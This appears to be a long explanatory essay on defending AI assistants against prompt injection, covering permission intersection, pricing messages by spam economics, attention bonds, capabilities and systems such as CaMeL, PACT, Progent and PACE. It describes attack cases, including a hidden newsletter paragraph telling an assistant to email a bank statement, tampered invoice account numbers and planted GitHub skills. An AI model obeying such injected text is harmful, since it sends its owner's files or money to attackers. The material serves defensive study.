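The proof follows a run from start to finish. Reading something adds names to the list and never removes any. The model's output adds no permissions. Each action runs only if everyone on the list may take it, and by assumption the list includes everyone who influenced it. The proof makes no assumption about the model, which could be entirely under an attacker's control. (The paper also proves that a defence that sees only what the model sees can't guarantee this.)

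The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the hard part is building software that meets them. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt think the assumption most open to dispute is that the record is accurate. They describe an attacker who controls a mail gateway, delivers a harmless message from a trusted person and holds back another that conflicts with it. The record shows only the trusted person's name, although the attacker chose what the model read.

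### The rule applied to the four messages

Suppose the owner decides what the assistant may do on the strength of each person's words:

| Action | Owner | Roofer | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | yes | yes | yes |
| Email a few free times | yes | yes | yes |
| Book an appointment | yes | yes | no |
| Pay a bill | yes | no | no |
| Email a file to a new address | yes | no | no |

With only the owner's text in the context, all five actions are available. Adding the roofer's message leaves three, and adding a stranger's leaves two:

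- {owner}: draft, offer times, book, pay, send file
- {owner, roofer}: draft, offer times, book
- {owner, roofer, stranger}: draft, offer times

When the assistant carries out the owner's instruction about the invoice and the meetings, text from the roofer, the supplier, the stranger and the newsletter enters its context. The owner doesn't know the supplier or whoever wrote the newsletter's hidden paragraph, so both count as strangers.

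The hidden paragraph fails, however well it is written and even if the model tries to obey it, because a stranger isn't allowed to have the assistant email a file. The person who asked for a meeting can still get a reply with some free times. But the software also blocks the payment the owner explicitly ordered. Keeping the newsletter and the meeting request out of the context wouldn't unblock it, since neither the roofer nor the supplier may pay bills from the owner's account.

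The owner could try to get the payment through by giving the roofer and the supplier permission to pay. That would be dangerous, because a permission in Conflux's basic rule covers a kind of action and doesn't restrict the amount or the recipient. Someone who tampered with the invoice before the roofer forwarded it could then redirect the money. Conflux also has a check on these details, which might limit payments to an account the owner already knows. Payments to a regular supplier could then go through, but a new supplier would still need the owner's attention.

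Asking the owner to confirm the payment would satisfy Meta's rule. It wouldn't be enough in Conflux, where consent is a separate check that can block an action but can't replace a missing permission. The owner needs a way to lend the supplier the right to have this one bill paid. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt specify such grants, which can expire and work only once, but Conflux doesn't yet support them at runtime. For now, the assistant can't pay a bill it has read unless the person who wrote the bill has permission to make payments.

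The table also covers messages, which the theorem leaves out. Conflux doesn't apply the intersection rule to them. It separately checks who may see the information and whether there is consent. According to the paper, covering messages would require a messaging permission for each writer, like the two email rows above. This is a large gap for an email assistant, because the newsletter's attack consists of sending a message. An owner who wants the theorem's protection for messages has to extend the system first.

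Memory creates a problem that builds up over time. In Conflux, anything the assistant produces inherits the names of everyone who influenced it. If the assistant saves a summary of this morning's inbox, the summary carries the strangers' names, and opening it next week will remove the same permissions. The rule should do this, because a stranger's instruction may survive in the summary. But an assistant that keeps notes on everything could end up with very few that it can safely open before a payment. Biba noticed a similar effect in a version of his rule that lowered the level of files as well as programs, where careless use brought everything down to the lowest level.

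### Safety without a promise of usefulness

The theorem guarantees that the assistant won't allow privilege escalation, but not that it will get anything done. Software that refused every action would also meet this guarantee. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge this and make no claim about usefulness.

Their experiments don't settle the matter either, because they didn't test how well the rule stops attacks or how much legitimate work it prevents. They ran Conflux on AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic assistant tasks that includes attempts to hijack the assistant, but these runs only involved reading. The rule governs actions with outside effects, so it had nothing to block.

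A test without a language model is more informative. The authors set up 351 simplified cases, of which 208 were tasks that could be done safely and 48 were open to attack. They compared three ways of deciding whose permissions to check:

| Whose permissions the software checked | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases let through |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
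| Everyone who might have written the text | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

A simple sender check, which checks only the requester, stopped none of the vulnerable cases. Both versions of the intersection rule stopped all of them. The version that had to guess at possible writers refused about one safe task in six, while the version with an exact record refused none, so all the unnecessary refusals in these cases came from uncertainty about who wrote what. The last row shouldn't be taken as a forecast for a real inbox, because the authors built the cases and decided who had which permissions, and the test doesn't count tasks that fail because the owner's table is too strict, as in the roofer's case.

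Some tasks are difficult to handle safely even with a perfect record of who wrote what. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies coding assistants that choose a software package from a public catalogue, where each publisher writes its own description. The user asks for a package without naming one, so the name has to come from the catalogue. A system that accepts only names supplied by the user will refuse the task, while one that accepts names from the catalogue will also accept the attacker's. In the paper's experiment, a publisher falsely described a competing package as frozen, and an undefended assistant chose the wrong package in all 72 trials.

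Permission intersection requires the same choice. If publishers may not cause an installation, the assistant can't install anything after reading their descriptions, but if they may, the dishonest publisher may too. The same problem would arise if an owner asked for the best-reviewed plumber in town.

The rule also needs a table of who may do what. Companies usually have one, because they already decide which employees can edit records or approve refunds. Conflux uses that table directly, so a company like Ava and Ben's doesn't have to write a separate policy for its assistants. A few home systems have something similar. Ji and colleagues describe a smart home with owners and guests, in which a guest leaves a message telling the assistant to open the front door, and the owner then asks the assistant to read out the messages. In their test, this kind of attack remained highly feasible against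 a model trained to resist injection. Permission intersection would block it, because guests aren't allowed to open the door.

A private person's correspondents have no entries in such a table. In a company, Ben's permissions describe what he can already do with his own account. The roofer has no account with the owner's bank or calendar, so a literal table would give the owner every permission and everyone else none. The assistant would then lose all its permissions as soon as it read an email from someone else. To avoid this, the owner has to invent a new kind of permission, covering what each person's words may lead the assistant to do, with no existing record to draw on. Companies have the same difficulty with customers and suppliers who write in from outside.

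An owner could manage with three columns like those above, but then the roofer, the owner's sister and the accountant would share the contacts column, even though only the accountant's email should be able to lead to a tax payment.

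## The case for making it costly to write to an assistant

Permission intersection limits what a stranger's words can lead to, but not how often the stranger can write. Some economists and computer scientists who worked on spam thought the real problem was the low cost of writing. If each message cost its writer something, attackers could lose money on average even if an assistant occasionally fell for an attack. On this view, the price of getting text into the context should depend on what that text could cause. A message that can lead to a payment should cost much more to send than one that can lead only to a reply with some free times.

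### How spam pays

In 2008 a team of computer scientists measured the spam business by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to send spam. Storm's operators passed their orders through intermediary machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in some of the spam so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

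Over 26 days, the spam they tracked included almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12 million emails. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Hiring someone to send that much spam would have cost about ten times as much, so the researchers suspected Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves. They estimated that the whole network took in about $7,000 a day from the pharmacy, but warned that their results might not apply to other spam.

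A spam business like Storm's is very sensitive to the price of sending email. Bill Gates once suggested charging perhaps a penny or less per email. A penny would have been more than a thousand times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned per email.

Spam also costs other people far more than it earns. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that it costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brings spammers and their merchants about $200 million in gross revenue worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue.

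Some scams take more work after the first email. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley considers scams in which many of the people the scammer pursues never pay. Someone who answers a few emails and then backs out has wasted the scammer's time. A far-fetched story about West African riches helps the scammer because it puts off sceptical people at the start. Herley also shows that if the share of suitable victims falls tenfold, the number the scammer finds can fall a thousandfold.

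Assistants could remove much of this protection. An attacker can get a file or a payment with one injected instruction instead of days of correspondence, and loses no time if the assistant ignores the message. Suitable targets also become more common as more people get assistants.

### Paying with computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, instead of charging the sender money. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, someone who writes ten emails a day will hardly notice, but one computer would need more than three years to send ten million.

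Their scheme relied on a central authority with a secret key. Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently and published in 1997, doesn't need one. It works like this:

1. The sender's computer writes a string containing the recipient's address, the time and a number it can change.
2. It puts the string through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length run of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
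3. If the result doesn't begin with the required number of zeros, the computer changes the number and tries again.
4. Once it succeeds, it attaches the string to the email.
5. The recipient's computer runs the hash function once to check the zeros. It also checks the address and time, and that nobody has used the string before.

With *k* zeros required, the sender needs 2ᵏ tries on average and the recipient needs one. Twenty zeros take about a million tries. A spammer can't reuse a solution for the next person on the list, because each solution contains the recipient's address.

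Some computers take far longer than others to solve the same puzzle. In 2004, a puzzle that took a fast PC ten seconds could take a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer, an hour or more. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) designed a puzzle whose solving time depends on memory speed, which varies less between machines. A slow set-top box took only about four times as long as a fast workstation to solve it.

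### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, worked out what would happen if every email had to carry such a puzzle. They wanted one hard enough to stop spammers but easy enough for the average computer, which by their estimate sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

seconds per puzzle = 86,400 ÷ emails a spammer's machine may send per day

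They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A machine cost about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, and a spammer who also wanted a wage would need to earn about $2 a day from it. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per email and could afford to do so again. At that price, 2,000 emails bring in $2, so the puzzle has to limit each machine to fewer than 2,000 emails a day.

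They then assumed that spammers steal computing time from a million infected machines. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, each stolen machine could send only 250 emails a day. To see whom these limits would affect, Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer steals a million machines |
|---|---|---|
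| Spam allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers affected, by daily total | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers affected, by busiest hours | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because spammers' machines can solve puzzles all day, while many people switch on a computer just before they write. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a gap of many orders of magnitude between honest senders and spammers, but the limits were only four to eight times the average honest use. They concluded that a puzzle on every email wouldn't work.

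A charge in real money would also fall mainly on honest people. In slides for a talk on the same work, Laurie and Clayton estimate that charging one cent per email would cost $91 billion a year.

Back (2004), in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that the calculation left out schemes, such as CAMRAM, that require proof of work only for introductions. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that such schemes might change the figures but said they would bring many complications.

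Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, proposed basing the puzzle's difficulty on the sender's record. Newcomers and recent spammers get a hard puzzle, which becomes easy after they send several acceptable emails. Liu simulated this with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mail. On average, each spam email took about 349 seconds of computing, and each honest one took about 52 seconds.

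The simulation answers Laurie and Clayton's objection only if the filter is that good. Prompt injection can be harder to spot than an advertisement for pills. For example, the dull email about a restructuring that OpenAI reproduced would probably not have counted against its sender. Liu also considers a simpler version in which approved senders are exempt and everyone else must solve a puzzle that takes more than 400 seconds. This version needs a list of approved senders, which OpenClaw already keeps.

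Requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle could also protect OpenClaw's approval queue, which three strangers can fill. If each request took seven minutes of computing, the queue would be harder to fill, though a determined person could easily solve three puzzles an hour. The roofer would also have to solve one, but only the first time he wrote.

### A deposit the recipient can keep

A fee charges welcome and unwelcome strangers the same amount. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a refundable deposit instead, which they call an attention bond:

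1. The recipient chooses a price for first messages from strangers.
2. A stranger puts up that amount, and the system delivers the message.
3. The recipient reads it and decides whether to keep the money or give it back.
4. The recipient can put welcome senders on an approved list, so they pay nothing next time.

If φ is the deposit and *p* is the chance that the recipient keeps it, a message costs the sender *p*φ on average. With a $2 deposit, a person with a sensible request who loses it one time in twenty pays an average of 10 cents per message, while an advertiser who loses it nine times in ten pays $1.80. Senders usually know which kind of message they are writing, so the same deposit discourages the advertiser more.

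Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a recipient who could keep every deposit might choose not to. Returning the money shows the sender that the recipient wants to hear more, and a reputation for returning it attracts other worthwhile senders. Recipients may also compete for senders who have time to write to only a few people. Two people who expect to keep in touch would gain little by repeatedly demanding deposits from each other. But Loder and colleagues also find that recipients may set their price higher than is best for society, because they ignore what senders lose when a useful message goes unsent.

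In theory, deposits can sometimes do better than a perfect spam filter. A filter can only block messages the recipient doesn't want, while a deposit lets the sender in effect pay the recipient to read a message that matters a lot to the sender and only slightly bothers the recipient.

When an assistant reads the mail, the owner may never see a message that came with a deposit, but somebody still has to decide whether to return the money. If the model decides, an attacker could inject an instruction to return the deposit as well as send a file. The owner or ordinary code would have to decide instead, perhaps after a delay long enough for the owner to notice a missing payment.

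### What happened when senders had to pay

Loder and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which Kraut and others charged for email. Senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, and a charge that varied with use reduced messages more than a flat fee for access. But recipients didn't treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading. Charging people to write to an assistant would probably reduce the number of messages too, but it would give the assistant no more reason to trust the text of those it received.

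Companies have also sold access to people's attention. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo planned to charge bulk senders for direct delivery to inboxes. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne expected this to reduce fraudulent mail but increase unsolicited advertising. A company with a profitable product can pay for delivery whether or not anyone wants its mail.

In 2012, Facebook tested a $1 charge for sending a message to a stranger's main inbox. In 2025, Telegram began letting users charge people outside their contacts to message them. LinkedIn sells credits for writing to people outside one's network and has returned them when the recipient answered within 90 days, which gives senders a reason to write to people likely to reply. LinkedIn keeps the money for unanswered messages, whereas an attention bond would give it to the person whose time the sender wasted.

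The studies and calculations above concern mail written for people, and none of them tested a price for writing to an AI assistant. The case for such a price therefore depends on working out how much an attack would earn.

### The break-even price

Suppose an attacker sends messages to many assistants. Let *p* be the chance that one message succeeds, *G* what the attacker gains from a success, and *c* what each message costs to send, including any price. An attack pays on average when:

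pG > c

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and gains the attacker *G*, the price of writing to the assistant has to be at least *pG* to make the attack unprofitable. Unlike a filter, a price works without recognising the attack. The price has to be higher when an attacker could exploit a more powerful permission, because that usually makes *G* larger.

The two examples below use a success rate of 0.5%, the lower of the two contest results from OpenClaw's documentation. The gains are invented.

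Suppose an assistant has a low-value permission, which is to tell anyone who asks when its owner is free. An attacker wants more detail from the calendar and can sell it for 10 cents. If each message has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the attacker's expected gain per message is 0.005 × $0.10, or a twentieth of a cent. A charge of one cent per message would be twenty times that gain, and few people with a real reason to meet the owner would mind paying it.

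**A payment permission.** The assistant can make purchases, and a successful attack brings in $200, about the average purchase through Muse. Each message now earns the attacker an average of 0.005 × $200, or $1. If sending a message costs one cent, the attacker still makes 99 cents. The price would have to be at least $1 to remove the profit.

The result also depends heavily on the model. With the 8.5% success rate from the same contest, every price is 17 times as high:

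| Attacker's gain from one success | Price needed at 0.5% success | Price needed at 8.5% success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.05 cents | 0.85 cents |
| $200 | $1 | $17 |
| $5,000 | $25 | $425 |

An owner who finds these prices too high can charge less by limiting what strangers can cause the assistant to do. If the software limits each payment to $20, the price needed at 0.5% falls from $1 to 10 cents, as long as an attacker can't get several payments from one message.

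Charging for each message also makes repeated attempts expensive. At $2 per message, 200 attempts cost $400, twice what one success would bring in.

Puzzles can't easily reach these prices. Laurie and Clayton calculated that a machine costing $1 a day could solve 250 of the 346-second puzzles, so each puzzle cost about 0.4 cents. That would cover the calendar example, but to charge $1 for access to the payment permission, the puzzle would have to occupy such a machine for a whole day. Computers have changed a great deal since 2004, but a puzzle that costs an attacker with efficient equipment $1 would still require the same amount of work from a sender with an ordinary computer, so large charges would have to be paid in money.

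### The cost of devising an attack

Attackers also have to develop an attack before they can send it. If that costs *F* and they can try it on *N* assistants, the whole operation pays when:

N(pG − c) > F

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and messages are free. In the calendar example, the attacker earns a twentieth of a cent per message, so they need 20 million targets to break even. One message to each of Muse's first 10 million users would bring in $5,000, so the attack would lose money even without a price on messages.

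In the payment example, the attacker earns $1 per message and needs only 10,000 targets, or one in a thousand of those users. Charging 90 cents per message would cut the profit to 10 cents and raise the number of targets needed to 100,000. At $1 or more, no number of targets would be enough.

The effort of developing an attack therefore protects unusual assistants better than popular ones. An attacker may not bother to study a system that 300 people use. The protection weakens if criminals can buy a ready-made attack, since the seller can spread the development cost over many customers. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools against AI agents.

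### Attackers who would pay anyway

The break-even price assumes that the attacker is sending the same message to many ordinary people. Someone targeting one wealthy owner or a company's finance department may spend weeks on a single message. If that message has a 10% chance of getting a $50,000 payment, the attacker can afford to pay up to $5,000 to send it, which no honest stranger would pay to ask for a meeting. Prices can reduce mass attacks, but the owner needs other protection against a determined attacker with a valuable target.

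Some attackers don't want money. A former partner might pay $20 for the chance to make the assistant delete the owner's photographs. The attacker gains nothing he could sell, so the owner can't easily estimate what price would deter him.

The owner's loss can also be much larger than the attacker's gain. Suppose a successful attack earns $2 but costs the owner $200, the same ratio of harm to revenue that Rao and Reiley found for spam. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, a charge of one cent per message removes the profit, but each message still causes $1 of expected harm. This doesn't matter if every attacker realizes the attack is unprofitable and gives up. But if some misjudge it or have other motives, the one-cent charges fall far short of covering the damage.

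Prices also deter attackers less when they can pay with stolen resources. The criminals in Laurie and Clayton's second calculation used other people's computing time, and someone who hijacks an account with money in it can likewise spend the victim's balance. The balance still limits the number of messages, so an attacker who finds $20 can send only 20 messages at $1 each. A hijacked account that belongs to one of the assistant owner's contacts is even more useful to the attacker, because contacts write for free.

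### Honest people who couldn't pay

John Levine, who writes about email policy, objected to deposits partly because they would shut out people in poorer countries. In *Attention Bonds* (2008), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, he noted that a couple of dollars would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might also have no bank account to pay from. Even a refundable deposit would exclude people who can't pay it up front.

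An owner could offer another way to make contact, such as an introduction from someone they know or a slower queue that the owner reads personally. Liu suggests introductions for strangers who don't want to solve the hard puzzle. The person in Ghana could then reach the owner without paying, but wouldn't get the assistant's immediate help.

Levine also expected payments to attract new kinds of fraud. Criminals could set up fake banks that guarantee deposits and never pay them, or trick people into writing to them and keep the money. The second trick could also work on an assistant that can put up deposits for its owner. An attacker could inject an instruction to write to a hundred addresses that the attacker controls. With a $2 deposit on each message, the attacker would collect $200 without needing access to the owner's payment account. The software would have to limit deposits the same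 way it limits payments.

Levine doubted that anybody could build the payment system cheaply. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day at the time, and he estimated that taking deposits on only one email in a hundred would mean roughly a thousand times as many. This objection is weaker for a single messaging platform that already has its users' payment details, and weaker still if only strangers put up deposits. His other argument is harder to answer. A deposit system needs reliable identification so that the money reaches the right people, but recipients who can reliably identify senders can judge them by reputation without charging anybody.

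### Text that arrives without a sender

An assistant fetches web pages itself, so there is no incoming message to charge for. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use this to reach many assistants at once.

Every project on GitHub has an address that includes its owner's name, which users often leave out. A user might tell a coding assistant to download "librepods", and the model has to fill in the owner. For recent popular projects, models often make up the wrong name, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker can therefore ask several models for such a project's address, see which false one comes up most often, and register it. Anyone whose assistant makes that mistake then downloads the attacker's text.

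The same method works for skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to assistants such as OpenClaw. Spira and colleagues tested OpenClaw with three models, and it fetched the planted skill in at least 80% of attempts. The attacker only needs to track which projects and skills are popular and register a name on a public site.

A registration fee would do little to stop this. Suppose GitHub charged $100 to create a project and 10,000 assistants read the attacker's page. The fee would come to one cent per assistant, well below the $1 the attacker could afford in the payment example, and it would shrink with each additional reader. Charging for every reader would avoid this problem, but an honest programmer would then have to pay whenever someone downloaded their free software.

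Even in an inbox, a price applies to only some of the people whose text the assistant reads. Suppose the owner charges strangers $1 and lets contacts and subscribed newsletters in for free. A stranger who wants a half-hour meeting next week pays $1. The roofer is a contact, so he pays nothing, and neither does anyone who changed the account number on the supplier's invoice that comes with his message. Whoever hid the paragraph under the newsletter's recipes also pays nothing, because the owner subscribed to it. Laurie and Clayton made a similar exception for mailing lists, since a list can't solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber.

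## The case for attaching permission to the request instead of the writer

The hidden paragraph in the newsletter is dangerous because the assistant can email a bank statement while reading recipes. The owner asked it to pay an invoice and arrange some meetings, and neither job involves a bank statement. Supporters of capabilities, an older idea in computer security, would say the mistake is letting the assistant hold all its owner's authority all the time. If it held only the authority the current request needs, it would matter much less who wrote the paragraph.

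*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that filtering out malicious text without limiting authority treats a symptom. Supporters of capabilities can make the same objection to ranking writers. The owner has to be right about everyone who gets text into the context, including a contact whose account has just been stolen, and one mistake can expose everything the assistant can do. The paper also warns that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause unless the software accounts for what untrusted text has influenced.

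### A compiler that served two masters

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story from about 1977 that he calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used and stored this data in a file called STAT in the SYSX directory. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

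Tymshare kept its billing records in a file called BILL in the same directory. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines this formally. A user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the request causes the deputy to exercise the privilege. The newsletter attack has the same form, since whoever hid the paragraph can't open the owner's bank statements but the assistant can.

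Hardy looks for the code at fault and doesn't find any. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some customers might have had a legitimate reason to do so. It could have refused to write to the file named BILL, but someone would then have had to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. At one point the rules for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare also added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

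Checking the sender wouldn't have helped, because the customer was allowed to run the compiler. Permission intersection would have saved the bills, since the customer couldn't write to BILL. But it would also have stopped the statistics, because they depended on the customer's program and the customer couldn't write to STAT either.

Hardy's solution gives the compiler two separate capabilities, one from Tymshare for writing to STAT and one from the customer for writing to the customer's chosen output file. A customer who can't write to BILL can't give the compiler a capability for it, so the compiler never needs to check file names.

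### Access lists and capabilities

An access list belongs to a resource and names the people who may use it. OpenClaw's allowlist is an access list for the assistant itself. A capability instead belongs to the user, and it names one resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of such systems, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966. They were designing the control software for a computer that ran several programs at once, and wanted one mechanism for sharing, protecting and naming things.

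Access rights can be shown in a table with a row for each person and a column for each file, where each cell lists what that person may do with that file. Each column is an access list, and each row is one person's set of capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes the common conclusion that the two are equivalent, arguing that the table leaves out how programs use their rights and how those rights change.

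Under an access list, a program asks for a file by name and the system checks whether the program is allowed to use it. The name and the right to use the file are separate, so a customer can supply the name while Tymshare supplies the right. A capability combines the two, so nobody can pass on the name without also passing on the right.

Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Someone with keys has to choose one, which gives them a chance to notice what it is for. An assistant that stays signed in to its owner's email, bank and calendar has ambient authority over all three.

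Access lists also tend to name whole people or accounts, because more detailed lists are harder to keep up to date. A capability system can give each run of a program its own rights. An assistant could then hold different rights for two jobs from the same owner.

A program that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy if it tries every key until one works, as Miller and colleagues point out. The problem is worse for a language model, because text in an email may lead it to pick the wrong key. If the key is a string of characters in the context, the email may also lead the model to send it to somebody. A safe design therefore keeps the keys in ordinary software and doesn't let a model choose among them after it has read a stranger's text.

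### How CaMeL separates the plan from the text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with two models. As in Fides, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, an arrangement that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes as a general pattern. CaMeL works roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the owner's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. It hasn't seen any emails or web pages.
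2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the second model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source. Anything it derives from untrusted text also counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the call's arguments (the details it contains, such as a recipient or an amount) with a policy, and blocks the call if they don't comply.

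*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the interpreter, not the model, sets the tags, so nothing written in an email can get it a better tag. The main model in Fides chooses the next step after each result, but in CaMeL's design the plan comes first. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to assistants that operate a screen, has the planning model write the whole plan in one go and never shows it the second model's answers.

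For the first half of the owner's order, the plan might look like this, with invented tool names:

```
email = find_email(sender=contacts["roofer"], topic="invoice")
bill  = ask_reader(email, "account number and amount due")
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The planning model wrote `pay` because the owner asked for a payment. It doesn't know the account number or the amount, so it leaves slots for them. The interpreter finds the email and gives it to the second model, which reads the supplier's invoice and returns two numbers. By the last line, the software has this record:

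| Part of the payment | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The decision to pay | The owner's order |
| Which email to read | The owner's order and contacts |
| The account number | An attachment to an email from the roofer's account |
| The amount | The same attachment |

The newsletter has no effect on this payment. The plan looks for one email from the roofer, so the second model probably never reads the hidden paragraph. Even if it did, it would have no tool for sending a bank statement, and no step in the plan sends one.

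Somebody could also hide an instruction in the invoice. *SPA* (2026), a later system with the same division between models, requires the second model's answers to fit a fixed format. If the format allows only digits, the account number can't contain an instruction to email a file. But a thief's account number would also fit the format, so whether the payment should go ahead depends on the policy for that slot.

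### Which parts of an action a stranger may fill in

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many systems check the wrong thing about such calls. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence what the email says, but it shouldn't influence who receives it. A system that makes one decision about the whole email must either block this ordinary task or let a malicious page redirect the message.

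The PACT system gives each argument of a tool call a role. A recipient, web address or bank account is a target, and the text of a message is content. Other roles cover commands, passwords, the selection of an object and settings that change what a tool does. Each role requires a minimum level of trust, so a web page can supply content but not a target.

PACT tracks the sources of each value. When it combines two values, it applies these rules:

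sources of the new value = sources of the first ∪ sources of the second

trust in the new value = min(trust in the first, trust in the second)

This takes the same minimum as Biba's low-water-mark rule, but it lowers the trust in only one value and leaves the assistant's other permissions unchanged. The assistant can read a stranger's email and still send a message to the owner's boss, as long as the boss's address didn't come from the stranger.

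For the roofer's invoice, PACT would treat the account number as a target and wouldn't accept it from an email. The only exception is when a trusted procedure certifies a value for a particular role. For example, an accounting program might confirm that the number belongs to the tile supplier. The number could then fill the account slot, but not another role, such as a command.

The record of where a value came from has to be kept across several steps. Otherwise, an attacker's address could pass from a web page into a saved note, and the assistant could later treat it as the owner's own information. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records which earlier calls supplied each argument. It treats a value that passed through two or more untrusted sources in a row as a sign of such laundering.

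### A new set of rules for each task

PACT checks where the details of a call came from, but a model could still choose a dangerous tool and call it with trusted details. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools the assistant can use for a given task. A model reads the owner's request and writes a policy, a list of rules such as "allow a Slack message if the recipient is Alice". Ordinary code then checks every call against the list and blocks anything that no rule allows.

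Sometimes the assistant learns partway through that it needs another tool, so the model can propose a new policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs no approval if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests this without relying on the model's judgement. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval from the user or from a rule the user has set. If a malicious email leads the model to request permission to send files, the request still needs that approval. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates in their tests on AgentDojo needed approval.

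*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives an earlier account of Progent and warns that policy updates could loosen the rules when a tool returns malicious text. The solver stops this from happening silently, but it doesn't help a user who approves every request or has set the approver to accept everything.

### Checking authority just before each action

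CaMeL's planning model is safe from injection only if everything it reads is trustworthy. That includes its tool descriptions, which may come from a public marketplace. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an add-on for sending email. One version contains instructions to fill in a standard template, and another contains instructions to copy a password into the message. The code is identical in both, so a reviewer who checks only the code can't tell them apart.

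PACE therefore checks each call just before it happens. It turns the owner's authenticated request into a capability with limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget, duration and delegation. Only the channel that carries the owner's request can create or expand this authority, so an email or a tool description cannot.

One check compares the effects of the proposed call with that capability. For the roofer's invoice, it would test whether the owner's order covers this payment, to this account, within this budget. A second check traces how data has moved to detect any route from untrusted text or a secret to a harmful effect. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the route, in practice usually by blocking the call.

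Li and colleagues prove their full set of guarantees only for a strict version of PACE, which keeps every cut and rechecks the final call. Their experiments tested a more permissive version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the owner's request authorises it, and can repair some calls without rechecking the result. Even the strict version depends on complete descriptions of what each tool does. PACE can recognise a secret that the model has copied or put into a standard encoding, but it can miss a paraphrased or translated one.

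### A token for one meeting

Capabilities also offer a way to help strangers without deciding how far to trust them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an AI agent's capability state the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the holder can pass it on, and any approval it requires. For the stranger who wants half an hour of the owner's time, the software might issue a token like this:

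| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Resource | The owner's calendar for next week |
| Operation | Propose one meeting |
| Limits | 30 minutes, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. |
| Expiry | Friday evening, or after one use |
| Passing it on | No |
| Approval | The owner confirms before the meeting goes in the calendar |

The owner doesn't have to know whether the stranger is a future employer or a con artist, because the token only lets either of them propose a meeting. The calendar also doesn't need a list of everyone who might write, because, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains, a service can check a token and the limits inside it by itself.

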